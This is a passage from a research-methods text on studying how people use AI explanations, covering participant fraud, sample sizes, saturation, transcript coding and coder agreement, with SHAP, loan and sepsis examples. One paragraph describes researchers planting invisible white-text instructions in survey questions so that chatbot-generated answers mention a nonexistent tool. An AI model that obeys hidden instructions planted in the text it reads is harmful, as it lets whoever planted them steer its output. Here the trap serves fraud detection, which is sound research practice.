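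Warning signs that people are posing as qualified participants include a rush of similar emails, early questions about payment, and vague answers. *From fishing village to atomic town and present*, a study of one local community, describes an interview with someone who had seen the study's advertisement on LinkedIn, kept the camera off and knew little about the area. The researchers then added screening questions about local health services, travel and jobs. When a later participant shared the study on social media, about 130 emails arrived within four days. A team recruiting loan officers could similarly ask them what happens at their bank after they refuse an application.

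No single sign proves that a participant is lying about their eligibility. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, the researchers suspected seven people in two online focus groups of doing so, based on a combination of signs such as unfamiliarity with British supermarkets and emails sent from other time zones. They did not consider an interest in the payment or a camera that stayed off enough to exclude anyone, which seems fair, since many honest people want to know when they will be paid.

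A real professional may also get answers from a chatbot, and questions about local knowledge won't catch that. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined four of their own surveys. They had used attention checks and questions on programming knowledge, but still found answers that looked AI-generated, mainly because different people told nearly identical stories. They couldn't be certain which answers came from AI. When they removed the suspect answers, the multiple-choice percentages mostly stayed stable, but the themes from the open questions changed more. This matters for qualitative research, where a few fluent, invented accounts can influence a theme.

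Researchers can set traps for participants who paste questions into a chatbot. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) added an instruction in small white text to each open question, to mention "Nexis", a tool that doesn't exist. Participants couldn't see the instruction, but anyone who copied the question copied it too. This wouldn't catch someone who retyped the question.

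Meeting in person is more reliable. *Can AI interview?* (2026) interviewed 41 students by text chat, but had them come to campus and sit in a room next to the interviewer's, partly so that they wouldn't use AI to answer. A live online think-aloud session is harder to fake than a survey, but people can still fake it, as Naqvi and colleagues' first round showed. They asked participants to keep their cameras on and share their screens, but a participant could still use a phone beside the keyboard.

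Banning AI can also make the task less realistic, because many data scientists normally work with a chatbot open. A team could allow a chatbot during the task if it appears on the shared screen and in the recording. This would not suit the screening interview, which is meant to find out what the person knows without help.

Recruiting through trusted contacts also has a drawback, because contacts tend to refer people like themselves. This may be one reason why 21 of the 23 data scientists had a master's degree or a doctorate.

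### How experts and novices used SHAP

Naqvi and colleagues gave each participant an online notebook containing data on Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who had survived. To explain the model, the notebook included bar charts of SHAP scores for the whole dataset and for a single passenger, and denser plots of how the scores changed with inputs such as age. A table compared a passenger with similar ones for whom the model made a different prediction. Participants read a tutorial on SHAP, then explored the notebook while thinking aloud, and could write their own code. Afterwards, they took a short quiz and answered questions about how they had worked. Sessions lasted 68 minutes on average.

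The experts usually started with the data and what the prediction was for. One wanted much more checking of the data before anyone trained a model. Another thought a passenger's cabin might be related to their ticket class, and plotted the data to find out. When they reached the SHAP displays, they tended to study one of each type and skim the rest, using the displays to check ideas they already had. If a display didn't convince them, they often wrote their own code.

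The novices moved quickly to the SHAP displays and based their account of the data on them. They studied each one closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the plots before answering questions. One saw that older passengers were less likely to survive, guessed that age had kept them from reaching the lifeboats, and wondered whether people with children had done better. This is a reasonable way to explore unfamiliar data, and the novices did slightly better on the quiz. But they rarely checked the displays against anything else. Women on the Titanic were far more likely to survive than men, but one novice remembered a plot as showing the opposite and decided that an individual prediction fitted this.

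Experts and novices each spent about 32% of their sessions on the SHAP displays, but they used that time differently.

The experts' caution also led to mistakes. Some of the displays suggested that the model had fitted too closely to a few unusual passengers. Several experts took this as a reason to distrust SHAP, although SHAP was only describing what the model had learned. Only two of the 12 experts correctly attributed the problem to the data and the model, and saw that SHAP could help them find it.

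Another expert wondered whether a SHAP score of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the amount by which the prediction would change for each unit of the input. It isn't, and a loan officer who reads the +17 for debt as a forecast makes a similar mistake. The participant counted as an expert in machine learning and had scored 77% on the AI test, but was not an expert in SHAP and rated their familiarity with explanation tools at only 3 out of 7.

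Novices preferred the bar charts and found the denser plots cluttered. Experts preferred the denser plots because these let them compare passengers and draw their own conclusions, though they complained that SHAP's displays were needlessly complicated.

### What "expert" meant in this study

The participants were between 21 and 30 years old. Half of the experts had been in their jobs for less than 18 months, and two for only five months. The study therefore compares young people with different levels of machine-learning knowledge. It can't show how people use SHAP after they have spent 15 years learning which models fail and why.

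The experts also rated themselves as more familiar with explanation tools (4.3 out of 7 on average, versus 2.7 for the novices), so their habit of skimming the plots could come from knowing machine learning or from having seen many SHAP plots. With a grid like the one for the bird app, Naqvi and colleagues could have looked for people who knew machine learning well but were new to SHAP, and people who knew SHAP well but had little knowledge of machine learning.

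Some of the findings may partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups. They confirmed who was an expert using the opening interview, in which people described how they would approach a new dataset. They then analysed that interview together with the rest of the session, and reported that experts described their work in terms of goals and experience while novices sounded more like textbooks. If the researchers classed people as novices partly because they sounded like textbooks, this finding adds little. What people did in the notebook is better evidence, because the researchers had settled the groups before the task began. They also set the group labels aside when they first coded the transcripts, although participants' descriptions of their jobs would often have revealed which group they were in.

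The instructions may have widened the difference between novices and experts. The researchers asked participants to "walk us through" their evaluation and to use the explanation tool to support it. Novices may have centred their work on SHAP partly because they were asked to use it, while experts may have felt freer to ignore the request. A script that didn't mention the tool would have been a better test of whether people choose to use it.

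Naqvi and colleagues chose the Titanic data because it is well known and needs no special knowledge. It is also a standard teaching example, so some participants had probably worked with it before, and almost anyone can guess that women and first-class passengers were more likely to survive. Participants could therefore reach sensible conclusions without understanding the explanation, and the experts had many prior ideas to check it against. They might have behaved differently with data they had no opinions about.

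Two of the paper's examples also contradict its table of participants. The paper quotes participant 12 as an example of an expert asking how SHAP values are calculated, and participant 23 as a novice who found the dense plots "noisy", but the table lists participant 12 as a novice and participant 23 as an expert. Either the labels are wrong, or the behaviour of the two groups overlapped more than the paper suggests.

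### Comparing people with themselves

Experts and novices differ in age, confidence and much else besides what they know. One way to separate the effect of knowledge from these other differences is to give the same people a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one.

For *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) recruited 96 native English speakers online and showed them how an AI had classified handwritten numerals. Half were the ordinary numerals that every participant had read since childhood, and half were in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Before each half, participants saw a labelled image of each numeral. They then judged 21 classifications, 12 right and nine wrong, each explained by three similar numerals from the training data.

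| | Ordinary numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications that people recognised as right | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average time on a wrong classification | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages exclude cases where people chose the middle of the scale. With the unfamiliar numerals, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes, although they spent just as long on them. Their ratings of trust in the system did not detectably differ between the two halves.

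Because the same people did both halves, differences in their knowledge of AI or in how careful they were can't explain the result. But the numerals themselves might explain it, since anyone would miss more mistakes if Kannada numerals were harder to tell apart. Ford and Keane matched the two sets using a measure of how similar the images were, but repeating the study with people who read Kannada and don't know the ordinary numerals would be a stronger check. Everyone saw the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

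Familiarity of this kind is only part of expertise. Reading numerals is almost automatic, and the gap between a script people have known all their lives and one they first saw a few minutes ago is much wider than the gap between a senior and a junior loan officer. The design also can't reproduce the effects of long practice on people's habits, including their readiness to overrule a machine.

An observational study could still use this idea by having each loan officer decide some household loans, which they handle every day, and some farm loans, which they have never handled, with the same kind of explanation for both. Half of the officers would start with the farm loans. Data scientists could explore one dataset from their own field and one from a field they don't know. This would show whether Naqvi and colleagues' experts were cautious because of how they treat SHAP in general or because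 they already knew who was likely to survive the Titanic.

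## How many participants, and what small numbers can show

How many participants a study needs depends on what the team wants to claim. One loan officer who misreads the +17 for debt is enough to show that people can misread it, but two groups of a dozen are usually too few to show that experts misread it less often than novices. Most observational studies of explanations have between 10 and 30 participants. Researchers justify these numbers with a rule from usability testing, with saturation, with information power, or with the sample sizes other teams have used.

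### The five-user rule

The usual recommendation for usability testing is five participants. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) bases this number on a formula. If a share p of all users would run into a certain problem, the probability that n people chosen at random all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the projects that Nielsen had studied with Thomas Landauer, a single user revealed 31% of the problems on average. With p = 0.31 and n = 5, the formula gives 84%, which Nielsen quotes as 85%.

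Nielsen expected five people to miss some problems, so he advised spending a budget for 15 people on three rounds of five and fixing the website after each round. Later participants could then find what earlier ones had missed. A study that describes how people use an explanation usually has only one round.

The 31% is also an average, and a particular group of five can do much better or worse. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. MeasuringU, a usability consultancy, says in *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* that five people reveal 85% only of the problems that affect more than a third of users.

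Many of the behaviours that matter in a study of explanations are rarer than that. The table shows the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once.

| Share of people who do it | 3 participants | 6 participants | 12 participants | 24 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 25% | 58% | 82% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

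If one loan officer in ten makes a certain mistake, there is a 59% chance that none of five participants will make it. A team would need 29 participants for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Saturation

Qualitative researchers more often stop at saturation, the point at which further participants add no new codes or themes. Many expect to reach it within 12 interviews, a figure from an experiment that Guest, Bunce and Johnson reported in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006). They had interviewed 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, about how women discuss sex and how accurately they answer researchers' questions about it. They analysed the interviews in batches of six and counted the new codes in each batch.

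The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes found in the Ghanaian data. The next six brought the total to 100, or 92%, and the remaining 18 added only nine. The 30 Nigerian interviews then added five, of which one was new in substance. Guest and colleagues warn that 12 interviews were enough because the women were fairly similar, all answered the same questions, and the study had a narrow aim. The result also depends on how finely researchers code, since a team with five broad codes will reach saturation much sooner than a team with 500.

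Later research suggests that 12 is enough for some purposes but not others. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* and put the minimum at nine interviews for listing themes and 24 for understanding the different things people mean by each theme. After nine sessions, for example, a bank might know that officers distrust the score for debt. It might need 24 to learn that some think the figure is out of date, while others object that the model ignores loans about to end.

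Wutich and colleagues also warn that superficial interviews reach saturation quickly, because people who get few follow-up questions raise few themes. Think-aloud sessions carry a similar risk because the researcher deliberately says almost nothing, so several sessions without a new code may only mean that participants said little.

Some teams stop recruiting after a fixed number of interviews in a row produce nothing new. Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, describe a rule by Francis and colleagues that requires ten interviews and then three more without a new theme. But three such interviews are weak evidence that nothing new remains. If 10% of people share a behaviour, three people in a row will lack it 73% of the time, and all 13 will lack it 25% of the time. Counting the codes that came from only one participant is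 more informative. If half of all the codes did, the next few participants will very probably add more.

In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation. In their view, researchers create themes by interpreting what people said rather than finding them in the data, so another reading could always produce a new one. They also note that a team that takes its themes from its interview questions will find them almost at once, because it asked everybody about them. They suspect that researchers often choose a sample size for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards.

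This objection matters more for codes that require more interpretation. Two coders could probably agree on whether an officer took the +17 as a forecast, and Braun and Clarke accept that saturation may make sense for such concrete codes. Deciding that an officer is using the explanation as protection against blame takes far more interpretation, and no number of sessions can show that such an interpretation is complete. Naqvi and colleagues stopped recruiting when all the authors agreed they had reached saturation, but readers would need a count of new codes per session to check this.

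### Information power and custom

Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, proposed choosing sample size by information power instead of saturation. The more relevant information the participants provide, the fewer of them a study needs. A study can use fewer people if its aim is narrow, its participants closely fit that aim, it draws on established theory, its conversations are rich, and it analyses a few people in depth instead of comparing many. By these criteria, a study of how senior loan officers react when a SHAP chart contradicts them needs fewer people than a study of what bank staff think about AI.

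Braun and Clarke find this more useful than saturation, and it makes a team think about its own study. But Wutich and colleagues point out that no clear guidelines exist for turning it into a number. Two teams could consider the same criteria, and one could choose eight participants while the other chose 30. Sim and colleagues object more broadly to fixing the number in advance, because researchers who develop their themes as they go don't yet know what they will be looking for. Funders and ethics committees still ask for a number, so Braun and Clarke suggest giving a provisional range and making the final decision once the team can see how rich the data are.

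Researchers often choose a sample size by custom. Naqvi and colleagues justified their sample of 23 partly by citing a paper on "local standards" at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Custom is a good guide to what reviewers will accept, but it doesn't show that a sample of 20 is enough just because earlier teams stopped there. Custom also varies, even within one method. For grounded theory, a way of building theories from qualitative data, the rules of thumb that Sim and colleagues collected range from five participants to 35.

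### What a count can support

Readers of a study of 12 experts will want to know what they can infer about experts in general. They can use probability to estimate this roughly if the participants are a random sample.

Suppose none of the 12 experts clicks past the explanation. If 22% of all experts did so, a sample of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time, so the true share could be anything up to about 22% at the conventional 95% limit. With six participants, the limit is 39%. Small counts above zero are almost as uninformative. Two of Naqvi and colleagues' 12 experts correctly attributed odd SHAP displays to the data and the model, which is compatible with anything from 2% to 48% of such experts. High counts are more useful. If 11 of 12 experts skim the plots, the true share is probably at least 66%, so it is reasonable to conclude that most experts do.

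Comparing groups takes more people. Suppose eight of 12 experts (67%) check the data before they look at the explanation, but only four of 11 novices (36%) do. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.22 for a split at least this uneven if expertise had nothing to do with who checked the data. If one more expert and one fewer novice had checked, the probability would have been 0.04, so the conclusion could depend on how a coder labelled two recordings. A team would need between 40 and 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

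### Why real samples support less

Even these figures are too optimistic, because people who volunteer differ from people who don't. Suppose half of a bank's officers would volunteer for a study of AI, and 5% of those volunteers click past explanations, compared with 40% of the other half. Across the whole bank, 22.5% of officers do so. A random sample of 12 officers would miss this behaviour only 5% of the time, but a sample of 12 volunteers would miss it 54% of the time. The 22% limit therefore applies only to the kind of people who volunteer.

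In a purposive sample, researchers choose people for particular characteristics, as Kim and colleagues did when they looked for users who knew about both birds and AI. This is a good way to find behaviour that is rare among users in general. But because the researchers decide how many of each kind of person to include, seven of 20 participants doing something is no reason to think that 35% of users do it. Recruiting through referrals adds another problem, since 12 officers who all learned to read the display from the same colleague provide much less evidence than 12 who learned separately.

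Participants also have to reveal the behaviour during the session. If 10% of officers distrust the score for debt but only half of them say so, the chance of hearing it from at least one of 12 participants falls from 72% to 46%. Guest and colleagues similarly point out that someone who doesn't mention a thing in an interview may still consider it important.

### The novices' quiz scores

Researchers can easily find an explanation for a difference that may be due to chance. After exploring the notebook, Naqvi and colleagues' participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs. The novices averaged 80.9% correct (standard deviation 16.4) and the experts 74.2% (standard deviation 17.3). Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap less to ability than to the novices' closer study of the SHAP plots, which they think helped the novices remember the plots.

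The gap is 6.7 percentage points, or two-thirds of one question. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is √(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12), or about 7.0 points. For groups of this size, the 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −8 to +21 points. Novices in general might do much better than experts, just as well, or somewhat worse, so Naqvi and colleagues are explaining a gap that may not exist. The groups are also uncertain, because the interviewers sometimes overruled the test scores, and a different grouping could change the gap. Even with clear-cut groups, a team would need about 100 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.7 points.

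There is better evidence that the novices read more. They spent 12.1% of their sessions on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for the experts, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from about 0 to 7 percentage points. But they may not have learned more from the extra reading. If careful study raised scores, the people within each group who spent longest on the plots should have scored highest. Checking this would test that explanation more directly, though the test would still be weak with so few people.

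### Dividing a fixed number of sessions

Suppose the bank can afford 24 sessions. If it only wants to know how its officers use the explanation, it should treat them as one group, which gives it a 92% chance of seeing a behaviour that 10% of officers share. If it recruits 12 senior and 12 junior officers, the chance falls to 72% within each group. With four groups of six the chance is 47%, and with eight groups of three it is 27%. The bank should therefore create a separate group only if it has a question about that group. It can record everyone's age and years of experience without recruiting by them.

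Nielsen recommends testing three or four people from each group when there are two groups of users, and three from each when there are more. These numbers are reasonable for finding faults in a website, because different groups run into many of the same faults, but they are too small for finding out how the groups differ. For that, Guest and colleagues suggest 12 people per group, which is enough to compare the kinds of things people do but usually not how often they do them.

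Equal groups are best for a comparison. If the bank split its sessions into groups of 18 and six, its estimate of the difference between them would be about 15% less precise than with two groups of 12. Unequal groups make sense if the bank cares mainly about one group, if one group is much more varied, or if one kind of specialist is hard to recruit.

When a study sorts participants into a grid by two kinds of expertise, comparing whole rows or columns is safer than comparing single cells. Kim and colleagues had only one to three people in each cell, but five to eight at each level of knowledge about birds or AI. If 10% of similar people share a behaviour, a cell of two has only a 19% chance of including someone who shows it.

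Keeping some sessions in reserve also helps. The bank could run nine sessions with each group, count the new codes from each group's last three, and give the remaining six sessions to the group that is still producing new codes. It should not base this choice on whether the expected difference has appeared, because stopping when a difference looks large tends to exaggerate it.

New codes that appear late may also mean that a group contains two kinds of people. Guest and colleagues' Nigerian sample included women on a college campus who typically didn't call themselves sex workers, and two of the five codes added in Nigeria were needed only to describe how these women talked. If the late codes at the bank all came from officers who handle farm loans, the remaining sessions should be with more of those officers.

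## Coding the recordings

A team must turn its recordings into coded text before it can count new codes. The researchers transcribe the talk, match it to what was on the screen, divide it into units and label each unit using a written codebook. They then compare cases and look for ones that don't fit the pattern they think they have found.

### From recording to units

Software can do most of the transcribing, but someone should check the transcript against the recording. Wurgaft and colleagues used Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that often transcribes silence as stock phrases such as "Thank you". Those are easier to spot than a missing "not", or "seventy" in place of "seventeen", which can reverse a code. In 1,240 of the 6,400 puzzle attempts they recorded, people said nothing relevant, although the software prompted them to speak more whenever they went quiet. People probably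 talk more when a researcher is present, but they still fall silent at times, and the transcript should show for how long.

Next, the researchers match each remark to what was on the screen. A loan officer who says "That's high" could mean the applicant's debt, the model's 46% or the +17. A screen recording often shows which one, so the transcript needs a column for what the officer had open, pointed at or clicked.

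The researchers also decide how much talk or action each label covers. If the unit is a whole decision, they can easily compare codes with outcomes, as Chen and colleagues did when they coded how people came to override the model. If the unit is a single thought, they can follow the order in which an officer noticed things and changed their mind. If the unit is a glance at the explanation, they can study what participants do each time they consult it, including when participants say nothing.

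McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) warn in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* that splitting talk into segments can change its meaning. "So they'd be fine" may be a misreading of a score if it follows a remark about the +17, or a judgment about the applicant if it follows a remark about their job. Coders should therefore read the whole case, even if they label it one thought at a time. The choice of unit also affects the counts. If each thought is a unit, talkative participants contribute more units, so a code that covers 30% of all thoughts may come mostly from two people.

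### One minute of a session, coded

In this invented excerpt, a loan officer considers the application for $12,000. The officer reads the file first, then clicks to see the model's prediction and the column of scores.

| Time | On the screen | What the officer says | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | File | "Nine years in the same job, that's good." | Judges an input |
| 0:11 | File | "Debt's forty-one per cent. Hmm. High." | Judges an input |
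| 0:19 | File | "Probably a no." | First plan: refuse |
| 0:26 | Prediction appears | "Forty-six. So it's a no from that as well." | Notes agreement with the model |
| 0:33 | Pointer on score for debt | "And that's the debt, plus seventeen." | Reads the explanation |
| 0:37 | Pointer on score for debt | "So if they cleared that, they'd be under the cut-off." | Treats a score as a forecast |
| 0:45 | Opens notes in file | "Hang on, there's a car loan. Ends next month." | Finds new information |
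| 0:56 | Notes in file | "It won't know that." | Believes the model lacks information |
| 1:02 | Scores | Silent for nine seconds | Silence |
| 1:11 | Clicks "approve" | "Yeah, I'd give them the loan." | Final decision: override |

If the team had given the whole decision one code, it would probably have been "overrides the model because of missing information". That code would be accurate but would omit the mistake at 0:37, when the officer subtracted 17 from 46 and concluded that clearing the debt would bring the applicant under the 30% cut-off. The officer had a good reason and a bad one for approving the loan, and the excerpt doesn't show which counted for more.

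At 0:26 the officer says only that the two answers match, not that this made them surer, so the remark doesn't support the label "takes the prediction as confirmation". After seeing the score for debt, the officer went back to the file to look for the car loan. The score may have prompted this, but the officer had already called the debt high before seeing any score, so the coder should record the order of events and leave the cause open.

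A codebook entry needs a definition, a rule for what to leave out and an example. For "treats a score as a forecast", the entry could be: "Use when the participant says or clearly implies that changing an input would change the prediction by the size of that input's score. Do not use when they only call the input important. Example: 'Without the missed payments they'd be at thirty-four.'" Codes come from both the research question and the first few transcripts. When a team changes a definition, it has to recheck the transcripts it has already coded. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* recommends keeping a record of such changes and agreeing on how to settle disagreements.

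### Blind coding and cases that don't fit

Coders should not know whether a decision was right. The remark "It won't know that" can look like an excuse for ignoring the model if they know the applicant later defaulted, and like insight if they know the applicant repaid. McDonald and colleagues recommend several coders to reduce the effect of any one person's expectations. But coders on the same team often expect the same result, so it is worth hiding the outcomes as well. One researcher can keep them in a separate file until the others have finished coding. If the study compares groups, such as senior and junior officers, the coders should not see those labels either.

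Once the coding is complete, the team adds the outcomes and compares cases. Suppose officers seem to override the model when they have information that it lacks. The researchers should then look for officers who knew about the car loan and refused the applicant anyway, and for officers who overrode the model without any such knowledge. Perhaps three officers saw the note about the car loan but assumed that the model had already allowed for it. The more precise finding is then that officers override the model when they believe it lacks information, whether or not they are right. If the exceptions have no such explanation, the researchers should report how many there are.

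### Twenty-five physicians and a Sepsis AI

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues coded how different kinds of AI information affect the steps of a medical decision. They studied the treatment of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Physicians can give fluids, which raise blood pressure but may build up in the lungs, vasopressors, which also raise blood pressure, or diuretics, which remove fluid. Guidelines don't settle how to combine these for a patient with a complicated case.

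Two of the researchers first joined six intensive-care teams in four hospitals on their morning rounds. They took notes on the discussions, asked questions when they could and interviewed clinicians afterwards, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Clinicians mainly wanted help with complex patients, and their practice varied widely even within one hospital system. The researchers therefore chose four complex cases from real hospital records for the think-aloud study.

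The 25 participants in that study were fellows, physicians who have finished their general training and are starting to make such decisions independently. Each met a researcher on Zoom for 30 to 45 minutes and thought aloud while deciding all four cases, three with the "Sepsis AI" and one without. The AI found the 100 most similar patients in a database and displayed information about them. The researchers distinguished eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the patient, the risk of death, how often earlier clinicians had chosen a treatment, and a recommended plan. They combined these into seven screens.

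The physicians made three AI-supported decisions each, for a total of 75. The researchers used a partly crossed design, showing each screen with only two of the four cases, which gave 14 combinations with five or six decisions in each. Using every screen with every case would have given 28 combinations, with an average of fewer than three decisions in each. The partly crossed design lets researchers see whether several people react to the same screen in the same way, but what seems to be a reaction to a screen may be a reaction to the two patients shown with it.

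### What the researchers coded

Three researchers coded the transcripts, with at least two on each. They marked every hypothesis about the patient, every expression of uncertainty and every plan for treatment. They used the screen recordings to note which AI information the physician had looked at. For each thought, they also recorded what became of it and, where this was clear, what part the AI had played.

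One physician's decision about a patient with the pseudonym Richard Sullivan shows why it helps to follow each plan to its end. Richard had been in intensive care for two days, was taking several vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen. The physician thought his heart and kidney problems would make it harder to give him fluids, and so planned to give none. The physician also planned to stop the second vasopressor. After trying several options on the AI's screen, the physician saw that similar patients had done better with diuretics and decided to give them. The physician then decided to keep the second vasopressor, being "not necessarily in a hurry" to stop it. A coder who wrote only "followed the AI" would have missed that the physician kept the original plan to give no fluids and dropped the plan to stop the vasopressor.

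The researchers produced 544 codes, or between five and six per decision. Each code recorded an individual thought rather than a distinct label. The researchers sorted the codes by affinity mapping, which means grouping similar notes and then naming the groups. They first looked for patterns within each patient's case, then took all the codes that mentioned a role for the AI and looked for patterns across the four cases. This produced eleven "patterns of influence", which the table arranges by step.

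| Step of reasoning | AI information | What physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Considering plans | Any mention of a treatment | Considered an option they might have passed over |
| | A treatment that few earlier clinicians had chosen | Doubted their own plan |
| | A surprising prediction or recommendation | Found a new line of reasoning, sometimes against the AI |
| Updating the assessment | Unusual features of the patient | Looked for more signs to resolve a contradiction |
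| | A middling risk score | Gave a small trial treatment to learn more |
| Accepting or rejecting a plan | Information that matched their own view | Became more confident |
| | A recommended plan or a common choice | Adopted it, changed its timing, or argued against it |
| Comparing plans | Better outcomes or wider use for one plan | Chose that plan |
| | No clear difference between plans | Followed their usual practice with less worry |

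The largest difference appeared when the AI simply mentioned a treatment. All the AI screens for Richard mentioned diuretics in some way, and 12 of the 19 physicians who saw one considered starting them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 went on to give them. Physicians gave differing accounts of how the AI had influenced them, so the researchers found this pattern by comparing what they did instead. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.07 for a split at least this uneven if the screens made no difference. The researchers also noticed the pattern after the fact, so the effect is not established, though it is worth testing in an experiment.

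The unusual features had an effect that a measure of reliance would have missed. The AI flagged that a patient, Deborah Walker, had a history of heart-valve disease, although a recent scan in her case notes showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time checking her heart. They concluded that the old problem had gone and that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag suggested. None of the six physicians without AI decided to give her more than a litre.

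The researchers saw no influence from the features that the patient shared with similar patients, which they liken to a feature-based explanation. But physicians made only about 11 decisions with the screen that showed these features. If these features influenced one decision in ten, the researchers would still have had a 31% chance of seeing no effect. The same screen showed the unusual features, which probably drew most of the attention.

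### Weaknesses in the coding

The researchers treated physicians' own accounts of influence inconsistently. When physicians agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected them, the researchers did not count this as confirmation. In Richard's case, however, they inferred an influence whatever the physicians said. This was partly justified because they could compare physicians who had the AI with those who did not. Without such a comparison, a denial may have been the best evidence they had, but it was still weak.

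Physicians who accept a recommendation might have made the same choice without it. All six who saw the recommendation to take Richard off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most of those who had not seen it also judged that he could do without the drug.

Coders in this study did not need to be blinded to which answers were right, because there were no agreed right answers. But they knew what the AI had shown, so they could have attributed thoughts to its influence that the physicians would have had anyway. To reduce this risk, one researcher could have coded the hypotheses and plans from transcripts with references to the AI removed, before another added the screen events. This would not have hidden all signs of what the AI had shown, because the physicians talked about it often.

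The instructions may have affected what could be coded. Researchers asked physicians to explain their reasoning as if to a trainee who was shadowing them, which invites more justification than thinking aloud does. Physicians also rated how useful the AI had been after every case with it, which may have made them examine the AI more closely in the next case.

Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of decision, that more experienced physicians might reason differently, and that they did not measure whether any of the information improved decisions. Many physicians found some of the cases straightforward, though the team had chosen them to be complex. Each screen combined several kinds of information, so the researchers suggest future experiments remove them one at a time.

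### Do coders have to agree?

The researchers settled their coding disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had disagreed, which is common. McDonald and colleagues examined papers from 2016 to 2018 at two leading conferences on how people use computers. Of 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis, 139 mentioned some way of reaching agreement, but only 32 gave a statistic for it.

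Researchers disagree about whether statistics of agreement between coders belong in qualitative work. McDonald and colleagues see good reasons to calculate one when coders divide the recordings between them, when they apply a fixed set of codes, or when the findings depend on counts. They see little reason to do so when codes are only a step towards a theory, or when the analysis relies on one researcher's long experience of a workplace. Pressure to agree can also lead coders to drop an unusual reading that happens to be the most perceptive. In their own study, McDonald and colleagues measured agreement on which papers to include, but not on whether a paper mentioned a given practice, because judging the latter took almost no interpretation.

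The most common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. For example, it can measure the agreement between two coders who each decide, for 100 units, whether the officer uses the explanation to check the prediction.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
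| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 units, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes to 40% of units and no to 60%. If they assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

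This is "moderate" on a widely used scale, but McDonald and colleagues point out that the statisticians who proposed it called its divisions "clearly arbitrary". With 100 units, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, which covers most of the "moderate" and "substantial" ranges. The true interval is probably wider, because units from the same person tend to resemble each other.

Kappa also depends on how common a code is. If both coders said yes to two units and no to 78, and still disagreed on ten in each direction, they would again agree on 80%, but kappa would be only 0.05. Almost all their agreement would be on units that neither had marked. Many interesting behaviours are rare, so a team should publish the table of counts along with kappa. The table also shows whether coders with matching totals marked the same units. In the worked example, each coder found 40 instances of checking,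 but they agreed on only 30 of the 50 units that either had marked.

A reliability coefficient is meaningful only if the coders worked separately before discussing the units, as the online lesson *Inter-Rater Reliability* stresses. A team that develops its codebook through discussion should therefore set aside some transcripts for a separate test of reliability.

In studies of explanations, it is best to measure agreement on any code that the team counts or compares between groups, because a few labels can change the result considerably. In the previous section's comparison, relabelling two people changed the probability from 0.22 to 0.04. For a broader interpretation, such as that officers use explanations to protect themselves from blame, quotations and exceptions are more important than a kappa. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two people can share a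 mistaken idea of what a code means.

### Language models as coders

Two studies from 2025 showed that language models can process far more talk than human coders can. Wurgaft and colleagues used the models to turn transcripts of 4,947 arithmetic attempts into graphs of the steps each person had tried. They measured agreement by how much one coder's graph had to change to match another's. All seven models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the human coders less than the two human coders agreed with each other. Current models would probably do better.

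But arithmetic is unusually easy to code. The possible steps are few, people name them aloud, and a program can check whether 8 times 3 makes 24. Wurgaft and colleagues ran such a check and had the models correct their errors up to five times. No program can check whether an officer consulted a score out of doubt or only to justify a decision. Even in the arithmetic task, the graphs could not represent remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here". One finding also depended on which model did the coding. In the graphs from Claude, people who worked backwards from the answer once were more successful than people who never did, but the association was weaker or not statistically significant in the graphs from two other models.

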